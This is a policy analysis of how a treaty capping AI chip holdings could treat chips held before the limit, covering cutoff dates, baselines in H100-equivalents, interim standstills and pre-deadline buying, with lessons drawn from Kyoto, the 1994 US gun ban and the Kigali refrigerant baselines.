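# Grandfathering and baseline declarations for AI chips held before a treaty limit

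## The problem of chips that already exist when a limit is agreed

An AI chip is a processor built mainly for training or running AI models, such as an Nvidia GPU or a Google TPU. Some proposals to slow AI development or keep it under control would have governments agree on how many of these chips a country or company may hold. Millions are already in use, so the drafters of such a treaty would have to decide how to treat the chips that parties hold when they sign. Grandfathering means giving existing holdings, or their holders, better treatment than new ones because they came first. A baseline declaration is a party's first formal statement of what chips it holds, including their type and location. Grandfathering relies on this information because governments can't treat old chips differently without knowing which chips, or at least how many, are old.

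The difficulty appears as soon as someone proposes a numerical limit. In a hypothetical example, country A holds 10 million H100-equivalents when the treaty is signed, and country B holds 1 million. One H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip. Unless limited, both stocks grow 2.6-fold a year.

If the treaty caps each country at 5 million H100-equivalents, A has to give up half of what it owns. Those chips would have cost between $85 billion and $125 billion, excluding servers and buildings, at the purchase prices that Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the supply of computing power, uses for Nvidia's H100 and newer B300. A cap of 20 million would not require A to give up any chips. A could double its stock before reaching the cap, in a little under nine months, and B could keep growing for about three years. The obvious compromise is to keep the cap at 5 million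 and exempt existing chips, but A could then hold its 10 million old H100-equivalents plus 5 million new ones, three times the treaty's figure, and the cap would not slow its growth for the first five months. The main argument for the exemption is that A could otherwise refuse to sign.

### Where the negotiations stand

No government has accepted a cap on AI chips, and the public debate in autumn 2026 was mostly about other things. On 12 September, Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, called for an immediate slowdown in AI development, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceXAI quickly agreed (Berkowitz, *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*, 2026). Berkowitz's follow-up, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (2026), reported that the four biggest AI labs all endorsed a slower pace within nine hours.

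*AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (ABC News, 2026) describes several international agreements that Amodei thought possible. He judged a ban on a few plainly dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, the most feasible. Getting the United States and its adversaries to test models before release would be harder, and a "speed limit" on AI systems that build better versions of themselves would be harder still. None of these is a cap on chips, although Amodei did compare his plan to the Cold War treaties that capped missiles and left each side its deterrent. Berkowitz also reported that Sarah Heck, Anthropic's public policy chief, asked the US government to block sales of the most advanced chips to countries such as China. That would restrict what China can buy but would not affect existing chips.

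*The case for an AI speed limit collapsed in a weekend* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that President Trump rejected a slowdown within the weekend, arguing that America must stay ahead of China. It adds that Amodei himself conceded that a verifiable US-Chinese limit may be out of reach. Trump blamed "very negative forces" for exaggerated fears, according to The Times of Israel in *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*. Those fears still put AI at the top of the agenda for his September summit with President Xi Jinping, according to the Atlantic Council in *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026). Neither that summit nor their further talks on AI in Shenzhen in November produced a cap on chips. After the summit, the US government announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, Axios reported. After the Shenzhen talks, Trump said they had agreed on the need for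 "joint guardrails" but gave no details, Catherine Thorbecke wrote in *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026).

At least one private proposal would in effect grandfather existing data centres. *Slowing Down the Race to Superintelligence*, a post on the blog Continuations, suggests that the United States and China negotiate a limit on how many gigawatts of additional data centres each may build. If country A started with the equivalent of 10 million H100s and country B with 1 million, and each could add 1 million a year, A would hold 11 million after a year and B 2 million. B would have doubled its stock, but the gap between them would still be 9 million.

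No chip treaty exists, so the evidence on how to treat existing holdings has to come from arms control, pollution law, export rules, and a few AI treaties that researchers have drafted.

### What a drafter has to define

A stock limit caps the chips a party may hold, whereas a production cap applies to factories and a use cap applies to the people running the chips. An unpowered chip in a warehouse counts toward a stock limit but not toward a use cap.

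The cutoff date determines whether a chip counts as existing before the limit. If the date is 1 March, a chip that country A has on that day is a legacy chip, and one that arrives on 2 March is new. This rule doesn't define what it means to have a chip, which is unclear because the large AI developers rent much of their computing power from other companies.

The baseline is the quantity of chips that determines a party's later rights and duties. If A's baseline is 10 million and the treaty requires a cut of one fifth, A must reduce its holdings to 8 million. The simplest baseline is whatever a party held on the cutoff date, but drafters could use that date only to sort old chips from new and calculate cuts from a different figure.

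Grandfathering can attach to the chip or to its owner. Both versions permit the same holdings at signature, but the limits diverge as old chips are retired. Suppose country A holds 10 million chips when a treaty caps A and B at 5 million each. If the treaty exempts the existing chips, A can initially hold 15 million. Each exemption ends when its chip fails or is scrapped, and A cannot buy a replacement outside the cap. Ten years later, with the last legacy chip gone, A and B are both limited to 5 million. If the treaty instead gives A a lasting allowance of 10 million above the cap, A can replace every old chip and keep its 15 million for as long as the treaty lasts.

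The two versions also require different records. If particular chips are exempt, inspectors must be able to tell an old chip from a new one, probably by serial number. If A has an allowance instead, they need a reliable total as of one date and a way to count what A holds later.

It is uncertain how long an exemption for existing chips would take to run out. *AI Chip Sales*, Epoch AI's database of estimates, notes that AI hardware generally lasts several years but that the exact figure is disputed. Chips become less useful before they wear out. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) reports a median of 3.9 years between the release of a leading chip and the publication of the last frontier model trained on it. *AI Chip Sales* ignores retirements because growth has been so fast that old chips hardly affect the total. That would no longer be true under a cap tight enough to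 stop growth. Chips made before the treaty would then make up most of the stock for years, and their treatment would decide how much computing power the treaty allowed in practice.

### Counting chips and counting capacity

The number of chips is a poor unit for a limit because chips differ widely in computing power. In the third quarter of 2025, Nvidia sold about 541,000 of its B300 chips and about 17,000 of the much weaker H20, which it designed around US export controls on China. Epoch AI converts the B300s into 1.37 million H100-equivalents and the H20s into fewer than 2,600, or about 2.5 per B300 and 0.15 per H20. A party with 100,000 H20s and a limit of 100,000 chips could replace them all with B300s and raise its capacity about seventeenfold without exceeding the limit.

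Epoch AI calculates H100-equivalents by dividing a chip's peak number of 8-bit operations (simple arithmetic on short numbers) per second by the H100's, then multiplying by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many operations as an H100, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The number of chips and their total capacity can grow at different rates. In one quarter of 2026, the chipmaker Broadcom increased its shipments of Google's TPUs by about 65 percent, to roughly 800,000 chips, while the capacity shipped doubled to 2 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

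A weakness of the H100-equivalent is that it is based on chips' specifications on paper. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* estimates that capacity for running AI models as agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit capacity grew 2.6-fold. A stock limit written in H100-equivalents would have registered only the smaller increase. The unit is still a far better measure than a count of chips, and it suits a cap on holdings because an inspector can calculate it from a list of chip models and quantities.

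In January 2026, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the world's cumulative capacity at more than 15 million H100-equivalents. Epoch's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) later estimated about 20 million for the end of 2025. The January figure is probably lower partly because its Nvidia data stopped in late October. The five largest designers had also shipped roughly 20 million actual chips by late 2025. The match with the H100-equivalent total is a coincidence, because large numbers of chips weaker than an H100 offset the stronger ones.

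Not all of the 20 million H100-equivalents were running. Epoch AI estimates that about 16 million were running at the end of 2025 if chips take one quarter to go from sale to operation, and about 12 million if they take two. A treaty that counted chips when they were sold would therefore have started from a world total between a quarter and two-thirds higher than one that counted them when they were switched on. Most of the 90 percent confidence intervals in *AI Chip Sales* also span a factor of about two. That is good enough for studying the industry but too imprecise for a legal baseline, so the parties would have to declare their own holdings.

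Country A's 10 million is about half of all the capacity that chip designers had sold worldwide by the end of 2025. Country B's 1 million is a little less than the 1.19 million that Anthropic alone was using that December, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). The ten-to-one ratio is higher than the real one between the United States and China. Since 2022, 72 percent of the world's computing power has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*.

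### Why growth makes the date matter

The 2.6-fold growth in the example is the world figure that Li gives for the year to November 2026. At that pace a stock grows by about 8 percent a month and doubles in just under nine months. If chips rarely leave service, about 62 percent of what a country holds on any given day has arrived in the previous twelve months. The holdings of A and B around the day of signature look like this, in millions of H100-equivalents:

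| Date | Country A | Country B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| One year before signature | 3.8 | 0.38 | 3.5 |
| Six months before | 6.2 | 0.62 | 5.6 |
| Signature | 10 | 1 | 9 |
| Six months after, with no limit | 16.1 | 1.6 | 14.5 |
| One year after, with no limit | 26 | 2.6 | 23.4 |

Tanks and warships take a long time to build and stay in service for decades, so an armed force, unlike a stock of AI chips, seldom changes much in size from one peacetime year to the next. If a country has 10,000 tanks and adds 3 percent a year, setting the cutoff date a year earlier reclassifies about 290 of them. For country A, the same change reclassifies 6.2 million H100-equivalents from legacy to new, well over half of its stock. If negotiators spent a year arguing over the date, the quantity of chips under discussion would more than double in that time, while a baseline for tanks would hardly change.

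In the example, the ratio between the countries stays at ten to one whatever the date, because both grow at the same rate. But the gap between them widens over time, and so does the amount A would have to remove to get under a fixed cap. With a cap of 5 million, A would have had to remove nothing a year before signature, 5 million at signature, and 21 million a year later. If B were growing faster than A, the ratio would also shrink over time, and B would have a reason to ask for a later date.

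The capacity that chip designers add each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023, and growth may slow further. Bogaart and colleagues mention signs of this, but the signs are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between chip generations. Even if growth fell to 1.5-fold a year, a third of the stock on any cutoff date would be less than a year old, so the argument would still hold.

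## Choosing the date on which holdings are counted

A treaty could count chips as of a day before negotiations became public, the day of signature, the day the treaty enters into force (when enough governments have ratified it to make it binding), or some later day named in the text. It could also average each party's holdings over several years. If the stocks of countries A and B both grow 2.6-fold a year, these choices give the following baselines, in millions of H100-equivalents:

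| Basis | A | B | Gap | Records required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the three years before signature | 3.3 | 0.33 | 3.0 | Holdings at regular intervals over three past years |
| Twelve months before signature | 3.85 | 0.385 | 3.5 | Purchases and disposals up to a past day |
| Signature | 10 | 1 | 9 | A stocktake on the day, before inspectors have any powers |
| Entry into force, a year after signature | 26 | 2.6 | 23.4 | A stocktake that inspectors can check at once |
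| Fixed date, two years after signature | 67.6 | 6.8 | 60.8 | The same, with more time to prepare |

A holds ten times as many chips as B in every row, so the date would make no difference if the treaty set a world total and divided it in proportion to baselines. With a total of 11 million, A would get 10 million and B 1 million whichever row the negotiators chose. The date matters when the baseline sets an absolute amount. If the treaty caps each country at 5 million chips but exempts legacy chips, A may hold 8.85 million if holdings are counted twelve months before signature, 15 million if they are counted at signature, and 31 million if they are counted at entry into force a year later.

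The counting date also affects the relative size of parties' baselines when their holdings grow at different speeds. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's spending on computing power is growing about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold. If a treaty set baselines for companies and their holdings grew at those rates, moving the date a year later would raise the ratio of Anthropic's baseline to OpenAI's by a third.

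### What speaks for and against each date

The main advantage of a date before the talks is that no party can still buy chips to raise its count. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 used a date of this kind, 1 January 1967, to decide which countries counted as nuclear-weapon states. An early date also protects a party that slowed its buying before anyone required it to. The drawback for A is that 6.15 million of its 10 million H100-equivalents would count as new, which gives it a strong reason to reject the treaty. Each side can also look up what it held on any past day, so each will favour the date that suits it.

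Counting holdings on the signature date captures what the parties have when they make the agreement, and nobody has to reconstruct earlier holdings. But negotiators can anticipate the date, so a country that expects to sign in March can keep buying chips until then.

Lawyers may prefer entry into force, since that is when obligations begin and inspectors can start work. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives parties 120 days from entry into force to submit a register of their larger chip clusters. The draft doesn't cap holdings, but a treaty that did would need to specify which day the register describes, because a stock growing 2.6-fold a year gets 37 percent bigger in 120 days. The draft does grandfather AI models. It bans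 training above a set amount of computation, but it allows continued use of the 50 to 100 models already trained above that amount and limits only their further training. A developer could therefore finish one more large model just before entry into force and keep it.

Another problem is that no one can be sure when a treaty will enter into force, and one country may be able to decide the date. The Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty on greenhouse gas emissions, needed ratification by countries responsible for at least 55 percent of developed countries' 1990 carbon dioxide emissions. After the United States withdrew, the treaty could reach that threshold only with Russia (Morel and Shishlov, *Ex-Post Evaluation of the Kyoto Protocol*, 2014). A country in Russia's position under a chip treaty could keep buying chips and delay ratification until its stock was as large as it wanted.

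A fixed later date removes that power and applies the same day to every party, including those that ratify late. If the date falls soon after signature, as 1 July 1972 did in the US-Soviet freeze on missile launchers, chip stocks grow little before the count. The gap in that case was five weeks, which would add about 10 percent. A date two years after signature gives everyone time to prepare an accurate count, but by then their stocks could be nearly seven times as large.

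Averaging holdings over several years makes last-minute purchases less useful. If A buys an extra million H100-equivalents one month before signature, a baseline set on the day of signature rises by a million, while a three-year average rises by about 28,000. Averages suit quantities that go up and down, such as emissions in cold and mild winters. A chip stock mostly goes up, so averaging it has much the same effect as choosing an earlier date. The three-year average of A's holdings equals what it held about 14 months before signature, and the five-year average equals its holdings about 20 months before. A negotiator who wants an early date but expects resistance to the word "retroactive" might ask for an average. An average requires more records than a single past date.

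### The cost of waiting, and an interim standstill

A stock that grows 2.6-fold a year multiplies by 2.6 to the power of *m*/12 in *m* months. If 20 months pass between signature and entry into force, it grows about 4.9-fold, so A's stock would grow from 10 million to 49 million and B's from 1 million to 4.9 million. Even if growth slowed to 1.5-fold a year, both stocks would nearly double.

Entry into force could take longer than the twenty months assumed here. The United States and the Soviet Union signed START, which cut their long-range nuclear weapons, in 1991, and it entered into force in 1994. The Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gas emissions was adopted in 1997 and entered into force in 2005.

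Choosing the signature date doesn't solve this by itself. Suppose the treaty exempts the chips A held at signature and allows 5 million new ones, but nothing stops A from buying more during the 20 months. A then holds 49 million chips when the treaty takes effect, may keep 15 million, and has to give up 34 million. At the purchase prices used in the earlier estimate for A, $17,000 to $25,000 per H100-equivalent, those 34 million chips cost $580 billion to $850 billion. A's legislature probably wouldn't ratify a treaty that required A to give them up.

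An interim standstill is a promise, made at signature, not to add to holdings until the treaty enters into force. Under a standstill, A still has 10 million after 20 months and B still has 1 million, so the treaty takes effect with the holdings they negotiated over. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties already obliges a state that has signed a treaty subject to ratification not to defeat its object and purpose in the meantime. States could disagree about whether ordinary chip purchases would do that, so the parties would be wise to put the standstill in writing.

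The standstill text must say whether a party may replace chips that fail. It also needs an expiry date, because otherwise a country that signs and never ratifies could freeze the others' holdings indefinitely. However, an expiry date gives a country that wants more chips a reason to stall until it passes. The treaty's inspectors would have no authority yet, so each side would depend on its own intelligence and on chipmakers' delivery records. Governments would also need power under domestic law to stop private companies from buying chips before legislatures had approved the treaty. B would spend 20 months at a tenth of A's level, with no assurance that the permanent limit would ever apply, but it might accept if the standstill let its holdings grow a little.

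Even so, a signature date without a standstill looks hard to defend when stocks grow this fast. The longer ratification takes, the more chips A has to give up, and the less likely it is to ratify.

### The Kyoto Protocol's 1990 base year

The Kyoto Protocol shows what can happen when a baseline no longer matches actual levels. Developed countries agreed to limit their emissions in 2008–2012 to a percentage of what they had emitted in a base year, usually 1990. Each received allowances for the five years, one per tonne of carbon dioxide or its equivalent in other gases, and could sell those it didn't need.

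The Kyoto negotiators chose 1990 as the base year for emissions mostly because the 1992 UN climate convention already used it and most countries had based their proposals on it. They considered an average of 1988 to 1992 but dropped it, partly because data from before 1990 were incomplete. Japan tried to introduce 1995, but the chairman, Raúl Estrada, didn't want to reopen one of the few questions on which countries had agreed early.

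The United States proposed 1995 as the base year for one group of industrial gases, because many countries' emissions of them had risen after 1990. Norway objected because it had cut its own emissions of these gases in those years, and a 1995 base would have penalised it for acting early. The compromise let countries use either 1990 or 1995 for those gases.

Meanwhile the Soviet economy had collapsed. Victor, Nakicenovic and Victor report in *The Kyoto Protocol Emission Allocations* (2001) that carbon dioxide emissions there peaked in the late 1980s and fell sharply in the early 1990s. Estrada's draft asked Russia and Ukraine to go 5 percent below 1990, but both took targets that let them emit as much as they had in 1990. Morel and Shishlov calculate that by 1997, annual emissions in the former communist economies were already 2.22 billion tonnes below their base-year level, a drop equal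 to 18.5 percent of all participating countries' base-year emissions. Critics called the resulting surplus "hot air". Most of the collapse came after the base year but before the agreement, so the baseline was already out of date when countries adopted it. The negotiators knew this, and expected the United States to buy much of the surplus.

Bulgaria, Hungary, Poland and Romania did even better by using base years before 1990, when their emissions were 15 to 17 percent higher. Victor and colleagues found that the earlier base years turned Eastern Europe's average target from a 7 percent cut into a 3.3 percent increase over 1990.

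Nobody could predict how large the surplus would be. In 2001, Victor and colleagues ran six scenarios for Russia and Ukraine, and the combined surplus ranged from 12 million to 1,117 million tonnes of carbon. Their central scenario gave Ukraine a surplus equivalent to about 880 million tonnes of carbon dioxide. Ukraine's actual surplus was 2,612 million tonnes, although that figure includes other gases.

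The 36 countries that took part had together promised to cut emissions by 4 percent, and their emissions fell by 24 percent. Morel and Shishlov estimate that without the hot air, the target would have been a 22.5 percent cut, so most of the apparent success came from the choice of baseline. Countries could also sell their surplus, and Estonia alone sold 72.6 million allowances for €388 million. Seven years after the first period ended, Carbon Market Watch counted 14.1 billion allowances still available from it in *Empty Targets* (2019).

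Governments tried to fix the baseline at Doha in 2012, when they set rules for the Kyoto Protocol's second period. They limited each country's new allowances to its average emissions in 2008–2010, which according to Carbon Market Watch (2013) made it impossible to accumulate new surplus allowances ("hot air"). Ukraine had pledged to go 24 percent below its base year, which would have let it emit 81 percent more than it did in 2008–2010. The new rule turned that pledge into a 58 percent cut from the base year. Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan objected and said they might not take part. PBL, the Dutch environmental assessment agency, had noted that cancelling the surplus of Russia, the largest holder, was possible but might drive it out of the treaty.

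One argument for the generous baseline was that Kyoto could not have taken effect without Russia. The exemption for A's chips rests on the same argument.

An old baseline was too high for Soviet emissions, which fell, but it would usually be too low for chips, because stocks are growing. The holder would then have to cut its stock. A chip baseline could also end up too high. If A has a lasting allowance of 10 million chips and its stock shrinks to 6 million because its chips wear out or its economy fails, it has an unused allowance of 4 million. Under Kyoto's rules, A could sell that allowance or save it for later. A chip treaty could forbid both, or cancel any allowance that stays unused for a set time. The experience at Doha suggests putting such a rule in the original text, because once countries have a surplus they will fight to keep it.

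### Objections to a date in the past

A past cutoff date uses a past fact to decide who may hold what in future, as Kyoto did with 1990. It doesn't make earlier purchases illegal, though companies that bought chips lawfully before the treaty can fairly complain if a later agreement treats them as if they had broken the law. The loss may also be smaller than it first appears. With a date twelve months before signature, 6.15 million of A's H100-equivalents count as new, but 5 million of those fit under the cap. A has to give up the remaining 1.15 million, which cost $20 billion to $29 billion. That is a large loss for the owners, but a government could compensate them. Scher and colleagues point to the Takings Clause of the US Constitution, which lets the government take private property for public purposes if it pays appropriate compensation. They discuss using this power to centralise chips,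 but it could also support a buyout.

The good-faith objection is stronger. A firm that ordered chips before it could have known about any talks wasn't trying to get around them, but a date chosen to catch opportunists would catch that firm too. One answer is to count holdings on the day governments formally announce negotiations, since anyone who buys after that has had notice. The announcement would have to come from governments. When the heads of the leading AI companies called for a slowdown in September 2026, President Trump rejected the idea within days, and a buyer could reasonably have concluded that no limit was coming. Some buyers would still rush to buy between the first rumours and the announcement. Later dates are also unfair to some buyers. If two buyers hear that a limit is likely and only one stops buying, a count at entry into force rewards the one that carried on, which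 is the same complaint Norway made about 1995.

Missing records are the most practical of the three worries. Epoch AI's data on who owns AI chips go back only to early 2022, with weaker coverage before 2023, and outsiders have to estimate ownership from earnings reports, company disclosures and press coverage. Kyoto also had gaps in its records. As late as 2001, Ukraine had reported no official figure for its 1990 emissions, and Victor and colleagues thought the data they used instead could be off by as much as 10 percent.

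Chip owners' records should be much better than the public estimates. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, so these five companies' purchase records would cover most of it. The hard cases are small owners, resold chips and smuggled chips. A treaty could put the burden of proof on the holder and count any chip without a dated record as new. That would be harsh on a small firm that had lost its invoices, but the opposite rule would let holders pass off new chips as old by discarding the records.

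## Buying before the deadline, and how to discourage it

A treaty that exempts existing chips gives everyone who expects it a reason to front-run, which means acquiring more chips before the cutoff date to count as an existing holder. If enough parties do it, the treaty will permit far more chips than its drafters intended.

### When buying early pays

Suppose a company plans to buy a chip next year but could buy it today. Buying today has a cost, C. The company pays interest on the money, may have to store the chip until a data centre has room, and misses the better chip that the same money would probably buy next year. But if a treaty caps chips and exempts this one, the company can hold a chip that the cap would otherwise have ruled out. Call the extra value of that V, and the probability of the exemption p. Buying early pays if

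p × V > C

If buying early costs $7,500 and the exemption adds $20,000, buying early is worthwhile on average when the chance of exemption is above 37.5 percent (7,500 ÷ 20,000). For a chip to be exempt, governments must agree on a cap and then decide to exempt chips bought this late. A buyer who sees a 50 percent chance of a treaty, and an 80 percent chance that the treaty would exempt the chip, puts the chance of exemption at 40 percent and therefore buys early.

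Both dollar figures are invented, and the real ones could be very different. A company with an empty data centre and waiting customers would earn money from the chip immediately, so C could be close to zero. Even a small chance of an exemption would then justify buying. V rises as the cap tightens, and it is also larger if the treaty gives the holder a lasting allowance, because an early purchase then secures the right to every later replacement.

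A cutoff date in the past lowers p, ideally to zero, while a discount lowers V. The discount factor is the fraction of a legacy chip that counts against the limit, from 0 for an exempt chip to 1 for a chip counted in full. At 0.5, a chip bought early takes up half a place under the cap, so the special treatment is worth about $10,000 instead of $20,000. Here is the sum for a buyer who starts out thinking an exemption is 60 percent likely:

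| Expected rule | p | V | p × V | Worth $7,500? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cutoff date still to come | 60% | $20,000 | $12,000 | Yes |
| Date already past, one-in-four chance that negotiators move it | 15% | $20,000 | $3,000 | No |
| Date still to come, discount factor of 0.5 | 60% | $10,000 | $6,000 | No |
| Date already past, same chance of a move, much tighter cap | 15% | $60,000 | $9,000 | Yes |

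With a discount factor of 0.625 or higher, buying early isn't worthwhile even for someone who is certain to get the discount. A cutoff date in the past is a less dependable deterrent. In the last row, the cap is so tight that even a small chance of a later cutoff date makes buying early worthwhile.

Governments may value chips for military reasons that are hard to price, and they react to each other's purchases. If A and B each respond to the other by increasing their stocks by 50 percent before the date, A still has ten times as many chips as B, but the treaty exempts 16.5 million H100-equivalents instead of 11 million.

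### Chinese orders before US export rules

The best evidence on buying AI chips before a deadline comes from Chinese companies that expected new US export rules. These rules stop future sales but let owners keep chips already delivered, so they effectively exempt every chip that arrives before the deadline. That gave buyers a stronger reason to hurry than they would have under a treaty that might not exempt late purchases.

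In August 2023, the Financial Times reported that Baidu, ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba had ordered about $5 billion of Nvidia chips. About $1 billion was for delivery that year, including some 100,000 A800s, and $4 billion was for 2024, according to DatacenterDynamics. Nvidia had introduced the A800 the previous November as a weaker version of its A100 that met US limits, and the companies feared that Washington would ban it too. In July, a dealer said that talk of a ban had raised the A800's price by 20 to 30 percent in about a week (TMTPost, *Four Chinese Internet Giants Said to Order $5 Billion of Nvidia Chips*). In October, a new US rule ended sales to China of the A800 and the faster H800 (Hetzner 2023, *Nvidia thought it found a way around U.S. export bans*).

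Nvidia gave a more ordinary explanation for the orders, telling Qian (2023) in *Web Giants Spend Big Each Year, Nvidia Says* that internet and cloud companies spend billions of dollars a year on data centre equipment and often order many months ahead. The Financial Times got its figures from unnamed people, and four fifths of the money was for chips due after the ban. The orders show that companies tried to buy ahead, but they don't show how many extra chips the companies received.

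Chinese companies including ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered at least $16 billion of Nvidia's H20 chips over three months in early 2025, ahead of a possible ban, according to two people with direct knowledge cited in The Information's *Nvidia Faces Dilemma*. Nvidia's sales in China over the previous twelve months were $17 billion, or about $4.25 billion a quarter. Even if those sales had been growing 2.6-fold a year, an ordinary quarter would have brought in about $7.5 billion, less than half of what the companies ordered.

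Front-running may not explain all of the difference. Companies can place orders in one quarter for delivery over several, and the release of DeepSeek's R1 model that January may have increased demand for chips to run models. In April the US government began requiring licences for H20 sales, according to the law firm Steptoe, so some orders may never have reached the buyers.

There is less evidence about high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need. Press reports in 2024, which relied on unnamed sources, described Chinese companies stockpiling it before the United States restricted sales that December. If the reports are right, a treaty that counted only finished chips would miss some early buying.

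In November 2026, Chinese companies rushed to rent chips abroad. They expected a scandal involving Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, to lead to tighter US rules on using chips in other countries remotely. Some contacted data centre operators about reserving capacity, and traders in China's grey market began stockpiling restricted chips, according to Reuters' *Exclusive-Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity* (2026). Reuters relied on three unnamed people and gave no amounts. Within a week the US government restricted this access, Chan (2026) reported in *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout*.

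The companies had received earlier warnings. The House of Representatives passed a bill on remote access in January, and by August a US agency was examining how Chinese firms rented Nvidia chips overseas (Stanciuc, 2026, *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips*). Tencent and Alibaba still warned afterwards of delays and possible cuts to their expansion plans (Kok, Yew and Ng, 2026, *Jensen Huang is back*), so any capacity they reserved in time was probably not enough. Renting doesn't add to the world's stock of chips, but it could raise a company's baseline if a treaty assigned rented chips to the company using them.

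Chinese demand was growing quickly anyway. In the quarter before the scandal, Alibaba's revenue from AI cloud and computing services rose 53 percent and its capital spending rose 60 percent, Chan reports. According to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI companies buy 1 million Nvidia GPUs in a single year*, Chinese companies also bought more than 1 million Nvidia gaming and workstation chips in a year to make up for a shortage of computing power, apparently with no deadline to beat.

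Fast growth makes front-running hard to detect. In the example, A would add about 770,000 H100-equivalents in the month before signature even without the treaty, so an extra 200,000 could easily be mistaken for normal variation. To tell the difference, an investigator would want to know whether sales of similar chips outside the rule also rose, and whether buying slumped after the deadline. The reports on Chinese orders cover neither point, whereas researchers have had better data on guns.

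### The 1994 assault weapons ban

In September 1994 the United States banned the manufacture, sale and possession of certain semiautomatic guns, along with most magazines holding more than ten rounds. The ban exempted guns and magazines made before it took effect. Congress required an evaluation, which Roth and Koper (1999) summarised in *Impacts of the 1994 Assault Weapons Ban*. They examined distributors' price lists from 1992 to 1996 and federal production data up to 1994, using guns outside the ban as a comparison.

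Prices of the banned guns and magazines rose by 50 percent or more in 1993 and 1994, while Congress debated the law. AR-15 rifles at least doubled in price in the year before the ban. Manufacturers responded by raising annual production of five types of assault weapon and their legal substitutes from an average of 91,000 in 1989–1993 to about 204,000 in 1994, which added more than a year's normal supply. Over the same period, output of two brands of cheap pistol that the law didn't ban fell by 35 percent and their prices hardly changed, which suggests that the increases weren't part of a general rush to buy guns.

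Roth and Koper note that their data were too limited for precise counts. Their production figures include legal substitutes, which manufacturers could have kept making after the ban, so not all of the increase was an effort to produce guns before the deadline. The production data also end in 1994, so they don't show whether output fell in 1995. Buyers of cheap pistols may differ from buyers of assault rifles, which weakens the comparison. Even so, front-running is the most likely explanation, because prices and output both rose before the ban and prices collapsed afterward.

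AR-15 prices fell to about their 1992 level once the law took effect and were still there in mid-1996. Manufacturers had made too many exempt guns and had also introduced legal versions with small changes. People who bought at the peak expecting to own collectors' items lost money. V in the formula turned out much smaller than they expected, partly because so many others had made the same bet. The same could happen to chip speculators, but a country that wants chips to train AI models wouldn't mind a low resale price.

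Guns last for decades, so the extra ones stayed in circulation. A surge of exempt chips would matter for less time if each exemption ended when its chip went out of service, but an allowance that outlasted the chips would make the surge permanent.

### Refrigerants and the Kigali baseline years

In the 2016 Kigali Amendment to the Montreal Protocol, governments agreed to cut hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), refrigerants that also warm the climate. Baselines for developed countries used average levels in 2011–2013, years that were already over. For China and many other developing countries, the baseline years were 2020–2022, so their producers had more than three years' notice of when output would count toward the baseline.

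Chinese producers also expected their individual quotas to depend on how much they sold in those years. Some sped up building plants to be ready in time, according to CCR's *A transformation from the second generation to the third generation* (2020). In 2019 alone they added 170,000 tonnes of annual capacity for the three main gases.

A price war followed. Securities Times' *The quota fight is settled* (2023) reports that Juhua, one of the largest producers, sold 46 percent more HFC refrigerant in 2020 than the year before, at prices 32 percent lower. R32, a gas used in air conditioners, cost about 18,000 yuan a tonne to make and sold for 12,000 to 14,000. Producers were in effect paying 4,000 to 6,000 yuan a tonne for a larger share of future quotas. A manager at another producer, Sanmei, said that sales would no longer affect quotas from 2023, so there was no reason to keep selling at a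 loss. China's Ministry of Ecology and Environment described the same motive in its explanatory note on the draft 2024 quota plan. The ministry had independent auditors check every producer's figures for the baseline years, and it held back part of the first year's quota to avoid more oversupply.

The pandemic also lowered prices by weakening demand, as Juhua itself said. Once the new plants were built, their owners had a reason to compete on price with or without a quota, because production of the three main gases used only about 45 percent of capacity.

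It is much less clear how far the race raised China's national baseline. *Alternative routes to green low carbon refrigerant transformation* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) puts China's 2019 production of its main fluorinated gases, which include more than HFCs, at about 1.6 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent. The final production baseline is 1.85 billion, but the difference doesn't measure the effect of the race, because the baseline is for HFCs alone and its formula also adds 65 percent of an older baseline for HCFCs, the refrigerants that HFCs were replacing. This addition gives some countries a severely overestimated baseline, according to the International Climate Initiative's *The 'HCFC adder' in the Kigali Amendment baseline calculation* (2021).

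The formula seems to have created slack well beyond China. Of 84 approved national plans, 69 set a 2029 target above the country's average consumption in 2020–2022, according to the Environmental Investigation Agency's *EIA Briefing to the 98th Meeting of the Executive Committee* (2026). In China, HFC consumption in 2023 was about 770 million tonnes, only 85 percent of the cap, according to the agency's *China's emissions of climate-harming refrigerants*. Companies clearly sold at a loss to win quotas, but the formula may have contributed more to the generous caps than their race for quotas did.

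### Ways to discourage early buying

The most direct remedy is an earlier cutoff date, ideally no later than the day governments announce the talks. This works only if buyers believe the date will hold. Each chip that A buys after the date gives it more to lose by accepting that date, and so a stronger reason to demand a later one. A buyer who expects this will keep buying. At Kigali, governments were still arguing about developing countries' baseline years with three days of talks left, according to the Centre for Science and Environment's *28th Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* (2016). Chip negotiators would do better to settle the date privately and announce it together with the talks.

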